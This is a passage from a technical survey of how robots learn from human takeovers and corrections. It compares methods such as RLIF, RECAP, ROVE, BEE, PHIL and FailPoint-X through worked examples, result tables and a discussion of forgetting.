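Takeovers that come too early cause a different problem. If a nervous operator steps in when nothing is wrong, Sirius ignores 15 good robot actions, which does little harm, but it also gives a high weight to a correction the robot didn't need. Expert Intervention Learning suffers more because it teaches the policy to avoid those actions. Spencer and colleagues varied the supervisor's tolerance in simulation and found that a moderate level worked best. A very strict supervisor used up effort and kept the car from meeting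 useful situations, while a very lax one gave it too little to learn from. MILE can explain early takeovers by a pessimistic mental model, but it assumes that people's beliefs about the robot are accurate and leaves the effect of mistaken beliefs to future work.

Disagreement between supervisors is probably the hardest problem. If one operator steps in whenever the gripper is 2 cm off target and another waits until it touches something, the same action appears in the data as both acceptable and bad, and no score can satisfy both labels. Spencer and colleagues tested a similar case in a racing game, where the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. Their method and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, and the final policy depended heavily on where training had started. A mixed team of operators might have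 the same effect, although the experiment involved no people.

Liu and colleagues avoided the issue by using one operator per task, but they warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. IWR's advantage held on average across three operators, which is somewhat reassuring, but IWR relies only on who had control and doesn't assess the moments before a takeover. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study of drivers, used Spencer and colleagues' way of labelling late takeovers but not their learning method, partly because such methods work well only if people step in consistently. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) allows the probability of a takeover to vary with the situation and the action, and tests human reaction delay separately because delay doesn't fit that model.

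Engineers could reduce the problem by recording which operator made each takeover and fitting a separate window to each person. Spencer and colleagues similarly suggest inferring the length of the bad stretch from the data when there are several experts or less skilled ones. Neither they nor the Sirius team tried it.

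## RLIF and RECAP: learning rewards and values from takeovers

The methods covered so far train a robot mostly to reproduce what a person did after stepping in, but the person may have done it badly. Suppose a safety driver in a self-driving car brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that clones this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down or changing lanes much earlier. The driver was still right to step in, and that decision shows that the previous few seconds of driving were bad. People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, especially on a robot with awkward controls.

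### RLIF: a penalty for each takeover

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues used a person's decision to step in as the only reward, so nobody has to write one for the task itself. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to cause as few takeovers as possible. The algorithm can learn from the person's actions as well as the robot's, so both go into the data, but the policy isn't trained to copy the person.

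In an invented episode, a car drives straight toward a parked van for four actions, and then the driver brakes. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. For each action, the algorithm adds up that action's reward and all later ones, reducing later rewards by 1% for each step of delay. The totals are about −0.97, −0.98, −0.99 and −1, so all four actions are penalized almost equally. In a second episode, the car pulls out at the first action and the driver doesn't intervene, so every total is 0. The algorithm couldn't tell from the first episode alone which action was the mistake, but by comparing the two it can learn that pulling out early is better.

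### When the robot surpasses the person

In the simulated RLIF experiments, two programs split a job that one person would normally do. One supplied the corrective actions. The other decided when to step in, with a 95% probability if it rated the corrector's action clearly above the robot's and 5% otherwise. The table shows results with the weakest corrector on each task. On the two walking tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and on the pen task the scores are success rates.

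| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF, well-judged takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

RLIF far surpassed the program that supplied the corrections, but the judge in these tests had extremely good information about the tasks. On the walking task, the judge's value function was based on data from a policy that scored about 110. When Luo and colleagues used a value function based on a policy that scored about 60 instead, RLIF's result fell from 102.9 to 66.8, and with one based on a policy that scored about 10, it fell to 33.6. So much of what the robot learned about walking came from the timing of the takeovers.

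Their theoretical bound has the same structure. Let V\* be the best achievable value, V_exp the value of the person's own policy, and V_ref the value of the policy the person has in mind when judging the robot. The learned policy falls short of V\* by at most

min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

δ is how much worse an action must be before the person reacts, ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the person's two policies, and γ is the discount for delay (0.99 in the experiments). The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum. If the best score is 100 and the person can recognise play worth 95 but score only 40 with the joystick, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger. The proof assumes that people usually step in when an action is worse by more than δ, usually don't otherwise, and wouldn't interrupt their own policy.

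If people don't behave like this, RLIF may only teach the robot to avoid takeovers. The highest possible total reward is 0, which a robot gets whenever nobody steps in, whether or not it finishes the task. For example, an arm that just hovers above the table gets 0 if the supervisor leaves it alone. The car in the example could also avoid the penalty by braking hard a moment before the driver would. The reward favours pulling out early only if the driver also steps in when the car brakes late. Supervisors therefore need to take over when behaviour is slow, useless or unpleasant, which adds to their work.

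In the real-robot tests, a person stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly. A robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the operator could easily stay alert.

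The learning algorithm also matters. Implicit Q-learning did badly here, as it did in the Sirius experiments. With well-judged takeovers, it scored about 27 on the hopping task, averaged over three levels of corrector. RLIF's usual algorithm, which is designed to combine old data with new practice, averaged 109.

### RECAP: predicting how long success will take

RLIF doesn't use information about whether the robot completed the task. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a value function on outcomes and uses corrections as one kind of data among several. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied RECAP to a VLA that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes.

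Both the VLA and the value function first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The VLA then learns a particular task from further demonstrations, after which the team repeats three steps one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
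2. The value function trains on all the data for the task so far, including demonstrations, autonomous rollouts and corrections.
3. The policy trains on the same data, with a label on each action that indicates whether it was better than usual.

The value function is trained on a reward of −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. In a successful episode, the value at each step is therefore minus the number of steps left. The network predicts this value from the camera images and the instruction, scaled to lie between −1 and 0 for every task. Like the Playhouse reward model, it scores how well the episode is going, but it learns from outcomes and elapsed time instead of marks on individual moments.

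The advantage of an action is how much better things went after it than the value function had predicted. RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second at the robot's control rate:

A_t = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

where o_t is what the robot observes at step t. Suppose, ignoring the scaling, that the value function predicts 1,000 more steps to fold a shirt, so V(o_t) = −1,000. The next 50 steps earn −50. If the prediction is then 950 steps, the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0, because the robot made exactly the expected progress. If the robot has found a corner quickly and the prediction is 900, the advantage is 50. If it has crumpled the shirt and the prediction is 1,300, the advantage is −350.

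### Advantage conditioning

To train a large policy with these advantages, RECAP converts each one into text that the policy receives along with the camera images and the instruction. It labels actions whose advantage is above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to produce the recorded action that goes with each label through ordinary supervised learning. When the robot works on its own, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

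This method is called advantage conditioning. Sirius gives the robot's actions just before a takeover a weight of zero, whereas RECAP keeps bad actions to teach the policy what the negative label means. The policy also trains without the label 30% of the time, which lets engineers compare its predictions with and without the label and exaggerate the difference. Too much exaggeration makes the robot's movements overly aggressive.

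Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, usually so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because the robot already succeeded most of the time but worked slowly, and a stricter threshold favours faster actions.

Two other ways of using the value function, applied to the same T-shirt and shorts data, completed far fewer folds per hour than RECAP. One gave more weight to actions with a higher advantage, and the other was a version of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The weighted method succeeded reasonably often but was much slower than RECAP.

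RECAP labels every action that a person took during a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. It uses the value function as usual to label the robot's own actions in the same episode, including those before the takeover.

This assumes that people always correct well, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite true. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts' corrections vary in quality and can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

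RECAP also has no separate penalty for needing a takeover. If a rescued episode counts as a success, the moments before the rescue may be rated only slightly worse than normal, because the person soon corrects the problem. A value function trained entirely on rescued episodes would see too little contrast between success and failure, as Liu and colleagues suspected in Sirius. RECAP's autonomous rollouts are useful partly because some of them fail, which provides that contrast.

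### Results, and how much came from corrections

The main baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations for each task, but before learning from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous episodes | Episodes with corrections | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round, two rounds | none | Throughput up about 50% |
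| Folding varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly in a factory | 600 s | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | Throughput about doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then rose after the second. The main text describes the 600 box episodes per round as autonomous, but the appendix calls them demonstrations. The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours straight.

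Much of the gain was in speed. If failures on the espresso task fell from about 20% to 10%, the success rate would rise by only an eighth. For throughput to double, the robot must have worked much faster, even allowing for the time failed attempts waste. Since Amin and colleagues say corrections do little for speed, a large part of the improvement probably came from the robot's own attempts and the advantage labels.

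The T-shirt and shorts task gives the clearest evidence of what autonomous experience can do, because it involved no corrections. Success rose above 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. According to the appendix, corrections became hard to provide as the robot approached the operator's speed.

In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. This result can't be credited to autonomous experience alone, because the appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes with corrections for this experiment, although the main text says the robot learned without any takeover data.

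RECAP shows that a robot can improve a great deal from a mixture of attempts and takeovers, and on one task from attempts alone. But none of the reported comparisons removes only the corrections from a task that used them, so the contribution of the 429 espresso corrections is unknown, much as with the co-pilots in the Playhouse.

### ROVE: when the person fumbles first

Labelling every correction as positive is riskiest when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, deals with a humanoid with dexterous hands. When the robot is about to fail, the software pauses it while an operator in a motion-capture suit matches its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate, pull a hand back, or take time to get used to the robot's position before they make progress.

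ROVE splits each takeover into this adaptation stage and the recovery that follows. As in RECAP, the reward is −1 for most steps and 0 for successful completion. ROVE also adds a penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage, whereas RLIF would place it at the start of the takeover.

Suppose the operator takes over at step 300, fumbles until step 360 and finishes the task at step 500. With the penalty at step 360, the return from step 350 is −649, while the return from step 361 is only −139. The value function therefore learns to rate the fumbling well below the recovery. If the penalty came at step 300, the return from step 350 would be −150, and the value function would rate the fumbling almost as highly as the recovery.

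ROVE also makes its value function optimistic by giving outcomes above the current estimate more weight in the training loss than those below it. If half the attempts from some situation return −100 and half return −500, ordinary averaging gives −300. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would instead give −140, close to what a good recovery achieves. A poor recovery then falls below the estimate and gets a negative label. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the tasks by hand, which provide more examples of recovery.

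Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. It also had the best average among the methods that learned from experience, including RECAP. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had. This is good evidence that copying poor corrections can make a policy worse, although it covers only two tasks on one kind of robot.

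### BEE: trusting people where they agree

A correction may be precise in one respect and arbitrary in another. People plugging in a charger probably all line it up with the socket in the same way but approach from different heights. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this difference in precision to decide how closely a robot should follow people.

A VLA whose parameters stay fixed proposes a short sequence of movements, and a small second policy adjusts it. A separate correction model learns from past takeovers how a person would change the proposal. For each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, it predicts an average correction and a variance σ², which is small if people are consistent. Reinforcement learning then looks for adjustments that complete the task, with a limit on

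ρ = (1/D) × Σ (a_i − h_i)² / σ_i²

where D is the number of dimensions, a_i is the robot's action in dimension i, and h_i is the predicted human action. If people vary by about 1 mm sideways and 10 mm in height, a 5 mm departure sideways adds 25 to the sum, while the same departure in height adds 0.25. The robot has to line up the plug as people do, but it can find its own way down.

After the same amount of online data, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average over three real tasks and one simulated task. RLT, which trains its policy directly on human corrections, averaged 57.5%, and DSRL, which can't use corrections, averaged 42.1%. The original VLA never succeeded at hanging a bag of snacks on a rack, but with BEE the robot succeeded 85% of the time. BEE also needed the fewest takeovers on the real tasks, although people still controlled 65.3% of the online training on the cloth task.

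The averages depend on when training stopped. On the phone-charging task, RLT had reached 58.3%, below the original VLA's 90%, but it rose to 96.7% with about three times as much data. RLT and DSRL also differ from BEE in other ways, so these comparisons don't show how much the separate limits for each dimension contributed. Operators can also be consistently wrong, and if they all share a bad habit, BEE will let the robot deviate least from that habit.

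### PHIL: stepping in before the mistake

ROVE and BEE try to learn from imperfect corrections after people have made them. Changing when people step in can also improve the corrections themselves. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, in which the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned movements as coloured paths in the real workspace. The preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. If the planned path leads past the carrot that the robot should pick up, the operator can take over before the gripper follows it.

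The policy keeps planning while the operator is in control, and the operator can see each new plan. PHIL treats a plan as rejected if the operator keeps control, and pairs it with the 1.5 seconds of movement that the robot carried out from the same position. It leaves out the last plan before the operator lets go, because that plan counts as accepted. A three-second takeover that begins just as a plan appears involves six plans and so gives five pairs.

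Training makes the policy favour the executed movement A⁺ over the rejected plan A⁻ by reducing

−log σ(β × (ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

Here ℓ is the policy's usual imitation loss, which is low for movements the policy is likely to produce, and β sets how sharply training separates the two. σ is the same function as in the Playhouse's Bradley-Terry model. The policy also keeps imitating the original demonstrations.

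With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL averaged 70.3% on real tasks with a diffusion policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a VLA, PHIL averaged 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%. These gains combine the effects of earlier takeovers and the new training objective.

The headset also reduced a side effect of ordinary corrections. If many recordings begin with a person backing out of a mistake, the policy may learn to back out when nothing is wrong. Policies trained on early corrections made about ten times fewer unnecessary recovery movements. But early corrections contain few real recoveries, so a robot trained on them may not know what to do after an unforeseen error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that recovery data can be valuable when a robot has to try again.

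Robots can also learn from failures without human corrections. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates alternative actions for failed attempts and chooses among them with models trained on videos of people. Average success over seven real tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for cloning, and nobody had to take over during the robot's practice.

### SimPT: copying and value learning on the same data

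These methods are hard to compare across papers because the robots, tasks and operators differ. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four methods using the same data on seven simulated tasks. They began with a VLA trained on 50 demonstrations per task and let it make 240 attempts. Whenever it failed, the software restored an earlier moment of the attempt, and a scripted expert tried to finish the task from there. They then trained with each method for 10,000 steps and tested each resulting policy in 1,400 new trials.

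| Method | How it uses the data | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the corrections | 82.1% |
| RECAP | Labels actions by their advantage | 76.5% |
| FlowPRO | Prefers corrections to failed actions, with a limit on how far training pushes the preference | 71.9% |
| Original VLA | Demonstrations only | 67.3% |
| DPO with supervised training | Prefers corrections to failed actions, without that limit | 63.1% |

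HG-DAgger, the simplest method, performed best on five of the seven tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that RECAP's value function overfitted the small dataset and that its predictions fluctuated from moment to moment, which made the advantage labels unreliable.

This seems to contradict ROVE, where HG-DAgger did worse than training on demonstrations alone. The difference is probably due to the quality of the corrections. SimPT's expert is a motion planner with full access to the simulator's state, and the software keeps only the corrections that succeed. These corrections contain no human hesitation, so there is little reason to avoid copying them. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of a person's decision to step in, because the software waits for the attempt to fail and then chooses where the correction begins. FailPoint-X, described in the next section, compares value learning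 with cloning at equal training.

SimPT also helped improve RECAP. Wang and colleagues trained the value functions so that none scored attempts it had learned from, and they smoothed rapid changes in the functions' predictions. Success in simulation rose from 76.5% to 79.4%, still below HG-DAgger. On a real robot that plugged in an Ethernet cable, with people providing the corrections, success rose from 72% with standard RECAP to 96%. These rates represent 18 and 24 successes in 25 test scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

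## FailPoint-X: a controlled test of training on an agent's own failures

In the SimPT comparison, the policy that copied corrections did better than the original, but it had also received more training. A policy sometimes improves with more training on its old demonstrations, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the corrections.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) controlled for extra training in *FailPoint-X* by training one copy of a policy on corrections and another on the original demonstrations, with the same number of updates. They also tested both copies from situations in which the original policy had already made a mistake, because a test from the usual starting point can't distinguish a robot that never drops a mug from one that drops it and picks it up again. The study gives the most direct evidence so far that corrections of an agent's own failures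 help it recover from similar ones, but it also suggests that the same training can make the agent much worse at the ordinary task.

### Collecting failures and corrections

Li and colleagues used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, as the policy and first trained it on 2,520 demonstrations from LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks. They chose ten of its kitchen and study tasks, such as standing two books upright on a shelf, or moving a wine bottle from a drawer to a rack and closing the drawer. Each task has five levels of difficulty. The first three change the positions of objects and the layout of the scene. The fourth usually brings in unfamiliar objects, and the fifth also rewords the instruction.

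The policy attempted the tasks alone, and a rollout counted as a failure if the robot took more than 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration. After removing near misses and faults in the simulated physics, the researchers kept 245 failures for training and held out another 384 for testing, drawn from different rollouts of the same tasks and levels. In about 61% of the failures the robot put something in the wrong place or picked up the wrong object, and in another 15% it knocked something over or pushed it away.

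One person annotated when each failure began. It is often hard to choose a single frame, so the annotator marked an interval from the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened. Most intervals lasted half a second to two seconds.

In an invented example, a robot's grip on a mug may start to slip at frame 200, and by frame 225 the mug is certainly falling. A program picks ten random frames from this interval and restores the simulation to each one. The operator takes over from each frame and finishes the task. This produces ten corrected demonstrations for a single failure, some starting while the mug is still in the gripper and others after it has slipped out.

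The operator controlled the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper when the user pushes or twists it. Each attempt could last up to 90 seconds, and after an unsuccessful one, the operator tried again from the same frame. Out of 2,823 attempts, the researchers accepted 2,400 corrected demonstrations from 240 failures. They set 80 aside to check their software and trained on the other 2,320.

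Annotation took 5.4 hours and the takeovers took 14.0 hours of active control, not counting other collection time. About 89% of attempts succeeded, and half of the accepted corrections lasted less than 16 seconds. One person therefore produced a fairly large dataset in roughly 20 hours of work, but only because a simulator can restore the same mistake ten times.

### The same amount of training on different data

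Li and colleagues compared the original policy with several copies that they trained further. Each copy had 12,134 updates, with 64 examples per update. The main ones learned from the following data:

- The control continued on the original demonstrations.
- The cloning policy copied the corrected demonstrations and nothing else.
- The mixed policy drew half of its examples from the corrections and half from the demonstrations.
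- The value-based policy learned from the corrections and from the failed rollouts that preceded them, using implicit Q-learning to decide which actions to copy more often.

For the recovery test, a program restored each held-out failure at the midpoint of its interval and checked that the restored state matched the recording exactly. Each policy had three tries per failure to complete the original task, with 1,200 control steps (one minute) per try.

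The researchers specified two confirmatory comparisons in advance, one between cloning and the control and the other between value-based learning and cloning. Both measure recovery on the 240 held-out failures in the first three levels. To pass, a difference had to be at least 5 percentage points and have a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The results for the mixed policy, the two hardest levels and all nominal starts are exploratory, so they are better treated as leads for further tests.

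| Policy | Recovery, levels 1–3 | Success from nominal starts, one-minute limit (exploratory) | Success from nominal starts, stricter limit (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Control: more training on demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Cloning of corrections | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Mixed corrections and demonstrations | 45.3% (exploratory) | 27.5% | 2.7% |
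| Value-based learning | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

### Recovery improves by 29 points

Cloning the corrections raised recovery by 29.4 percentage points over the control, with a 95% interval from 16.9 to 44.7. More training on the old demonstrations made almost no difference, so the gain must have come from the new data. The comparison also passed with time limits of 30 and 90 seconds.

The corrections helped even where the original policy seemed unable to succeed. At the 154 of 240 test points where it failed all three tries, the control succeeded 3.7% of the time and the cloning policy 46.8%.

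The benefit varied widely between tasks. Recovery on the task of standing two books upright rose from 12.5% with the control to 86.1% with cloning, but on the wine bottle task it fell from 12.5% to 11.1%. Eight of the ten tasks improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. In an exploratory test at the two hardest levels, recovery rose from 6.0% to 36.8%. The training data included corrections from those levels, so they were not new to the policy.

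The confidence interval reflects variation between tasks but not between training runs, since Li and colleagues trained each policy only once. A second run with the same data might give a somewhat different result, though chance in training is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The study doesn't compare corrections with new ordinary demonstrations that take the same amount of human time. The control reuses demonstrations that the policy has already learned from, so it isn't surprising that 20 hours of new human work helps more. Mandlekar and colleagues' threading experiment showed that corrections aren't always better than new demonstrations when both take the same amount of human time. New demonstrations would probably help less with recovery, because few would begin with a fallen mug, but the size of the difference is unknown.

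Also unlike in most earlier studies, a program chose when each takeover began, with no human delay. Both the training corrections and the tests started within a short interval around the mistake, so the robot practised on situations very similar to those in the test. The 29.4 points are therefore evidence that corrective actions near a failure are useful, but not that people judge well when to take over. Li and colleagues list takeover timing among the questions they did not study.

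One person did all the annotation and operated the arm for every takeover. This operator and the coordinator who approved the data both co-wrote the study and knew its hypotheses. The operator also discarded 71 successful attempts without a fixed rule. A simulator program scored the tests, which left little room for bias in the results, but a less motivated operator might have produced worse corrections. The whole study was done in simulation with one version of one policy.

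### Value-based learning adds little

The value-based policy recovered 53.5% of the time, 1.5 points more than cloning (calculated before rounding). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 5.1 points, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a gain. With only ten tasks, it would fail to detect a true gain of 5 points about half the time if the standard deviation of the effect across tasks were about 7 points.

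Li and colleagues gave the value function a reward of +1 at the end of each corrected demonstration and −1 at the midpoint of each failure interval. They then calculated an advantage A for each recorded group of ten actions. Training drew each group with a probability proportional to

w = min(e^(A/σ), 100)

where σ is the standard deviation of the advantages. A group one standard deviation above zero therefore appears about 2.7 times as often as one with an advantage of zero, and a group one standard deviation below appears about 0.37 times as often. If the function works well, the policy learns mostly from the better actions.

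The function failed a check the researchers had planned: it gave actions just before a failure an average weight of 5.63, and those from corrections only 1.54. The median weight was higher for corrections, as it should have been, so a minority of very high weights caused the problem. This had a limited effect on the policy because pre-failure actions made up only 1.5% of the data, and about 95% of the examples it trained on still came from corrections. Training was therefore mostly a weighted form of cloning.

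In an exploratory test, the value function had more influence. For each choice of movements, the cloning policy generated 32 candidates and the robot carried out the one with the highest value. Recovery fell to 40.7%, compared with 52.1% when the robot carried out the first of the 32. The function tended to give larger movements higher values, and its two networks often gave their highest values to different candidates.

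So the result is only weak evidence against value learning in general. RECAP's value function, for example, had far more data and learned from complete attempts with known outcomes. But one explanation for implicit Q-learning's poor performance in the Sirius experiments is that every recording ended in success, and the result undermines that explanation. This dataset contained hundreds of real failures, and the value function still didn't provide a clear benefit.

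### Ordinary performance falls

From nominal starts, the cloning policy succeeded within one minute 14.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the original policy, a loss of 30.0 points before rounding (95% interval 22.6 to 37.9). It never succeeded on five of the ten tasks. The control improved slightly, so further training in general cannot explain the loss.

Over all five levels, the cloning policy recovered from 46.3% of restored failures but succeeded from only 14.0% of nominal starts. A likely reason is that the corrections begin partway through a task, often with the object already in the gripper or near its destination, so they contain few examples of the first steps, such as approaching the right book on a tidy desk.

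Mixing in demonstrations reduced the loss to 16.5 points (10.0 to 22.4), but recovery was 6.7 points lower than with cloning alone. The fixed training budget may explain some of this decrease. Half of the mixed policy's updates used demonstrations, so it was trained on each correction about half as often. More updates might have reduced the difference, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

The benefit of mixing nearly vanishes under a stricter time limit of 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration. With that limit, success fell by 33.2 points with cloning and by 30.9 with the mixture. The researchers chose this limit in advance, but they adopted the one-minute limit for nominal starts after seeing results for several policies, which is another reason to be careful with the more encouraging figure.

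Much of the difference between the two limits comes from the controls. The original demonstrators used virtual-reality controllers and could move the arm quickly. The SpaceMouse limited movement along each axis to a quarter of the full range, and the original demonstrators had exceeded that level in 19–25% of steps. The cloning policy copied the slower SpaceMouse pace. When it succeeded from a nominal start, it typically took 1.77 times as long as an average demonstration, while the original policy took about the same time as the demonstrators. Only 2 of the cloning policy's 61 successes met the stricter limit.

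For this reason, Li and colleagues say the loss is not purely forgetting. But slowness probably doesn't explain most of the loss at one minute. The average LIBERO-X demonstration lasts about 350 steps, and the one-minute limit of 1,200 steps is more than three times that. The cloning policy's success rate rose only from 11.2% at 800 steps to 14.0% at 1,200. If most of the failed attempts had been correct but slow, more should have succeeded in those last 20 seconds. In some, the robot was probably stuck or making mistakes, but the researchers can't separate the causes because they didn't record its movements in this test.

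Whatever the cause, cloning would have made this robot worse at its job. Suppose it makes a mistake in 30 of 100 attempts and fails all 30, but succeeds in the other 70. If training lets it recover from half of those mistakes but makes it fail 40 of the 70 attempts that used to succeed, its total falls from 70 successes to 45, even though a score based only on recovery would show an improvement.

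### Why training on weak situations can damage other skills

A network uses many of the same parameters in every situation, so training that improves the robot's response to a fallen mug may also change how it handles an upright one. If the training data include upright mugs, the loss rises when the robot starts to handle them badly, and later updates correct the problem. If the data contain only fallen mugs, the loss can stay low even as the robot gets worse at handling upright ones. Researchers call this decline in a previously learned skill catastrophic forgetting.

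Freezing most of the network doesn't necessarily preserve ordinary performance. Li and colleagues left the parts that process images and language unchanged and trained only a small number of parameters in the part that produces movements, but performance still collapsed.

*RECALL* (2026), another study of VLAs, found a similar effect when it trained a policy on recovery data without the old demonstrations. The policy succeeded 28.4% of the time overall, compared with 72.4% when training also replayed the old data. On tasks that the new data did not cover, success was 56.4% without the old data and 95.6% with it. More surprisingly, on tasks that the new data did cover, success was just 0.4% without the old data and 49.2% with it. Recovery data focus on difficult situations that the policy gets into, so they may not include enough of the task for the robot to finish it.

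Forgetting can also happen when the new data contain no failures. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on expert demonstrations of a few tasks brought success on those tasks to 93% but cut success on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. How narrow the data are seems to matter more than whether they show mistakes. But the title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) states the opposite finding, so the amount of forgetting probably depends on the model and the training method.

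The usual precaution is to keep some of the old data, as IWR and Sirius do. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) does the same with a VLA for driving, mixing samples from the model's original training data with the takeovers.

Adding recovery data can also improve performance from normal starts. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained real robots on four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup. With 50 ordinary demonstrations per task, the robots succeeded in 37.5% of attempts from normal starts and never recovered from a failure. With another 50 demonstrations that began from failures, they succeeded in 56.3% of attempts from normal starts and recovered from failures 52.5% of the time. People staged the failures in these demonstrations, so the robots would not necessarily make the same mistakes on their own.

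This shows that recovery and ordinary performance needn't conflict. Unlike the cloning policy in FailPoint-X, these robots learned from recovery and normal demonstrations together. The result doesn't show that recovery demonstrations are better for ordinary performance than normal ones, because there was no control with equal training or the same amount of additional normal data.

### OopsieRecover: corrections that apply only where they are relevant

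Another way to protect ordinary skills is to leave the policy's parameters unchanged. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) do this in *OOPSIERECOVER*, using a few takeovers to work out what the person was trying to correct and when the same correction should apply again. Their study came out shortly before FailPoint-X, so it responds to the general problem rather than to FailPoint-X's results.

After each takeover, the person also describes the correction in words and says what type it is. If a robot was about to knock a mug against a coffee machine, for example, the person might write that it should keep the mug clear of the machine while moving it to the tray. A vision-language model finds the mug, the machine and the tray in the camera images, and other software represents them as points in space. The model then writes a short program that calculates a cost:

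C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ × C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. C_correction is high when the robot repeats the unwanted behaviour, and C_task is high when it makes too little progress on the task. λ sets the balance between them.

In an invented example, the gate is 1 when the mug is within 20 cm of the machine, and the correction cost rises by 1 for every centimetre that the clearance falls below 5 cm. The VLA proposes two movements. The first clears the machine by 1 cm and has a correction cost of 4 and a task cost of 1. The second clears it by 4 cm but takes longer, so it has a correction cost of 1 and a task cost of 2. If λ is 1, the totals are 5 and 3, and the robot carries out the second movement. On the other side of the kitchen, the gate is 0 and the VLA acts as it did before.

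The software checks each program against the recorded takeovers. On average, the gated correction cost should be higher just before the person stepped in than during the correction. It should also be high enough to trigger steering at least once before each takeover. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the program. The trigger threshold comes from the lowest cost recorded just before a takeover while the gate was open. This makes the system sensitive, so it will probably also steer in some harmless situations.

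Bahety and colleagues tested their method on three real tasks, using three to six corrections per task, and measured progress as the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. Their method averaged 61.0% progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. It was clearly best in the original situations and in new scenes, but when objects had only moved within a familiar scene, its difference from the unmodified VLA was not statistically significant.

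The simulated results show that the form of the correction can matter a lot. In 25 test scenes with a coffee mug, the method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many. The method used the simulator's physics to predict where each proposed movement would lead. A real robot has to rely on a rougher prediction, so these results may be optimistic.

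The VLA doesn't change, so it cannot forget anything. But Bahety and colleagues do not report whether steering lowers success in ordinary situations, as it might if the gate opens at the wrong time. Ge and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their full system also has a gate, which it learns from labelled data. When they left the correction mechanism on all the time, success from nominal starts fell from 80% to 70%. Each figure comes from about 80 attempts, so the difference is only about eight successes, but it suggests that correcting can do harm when nothing has gone wrong.

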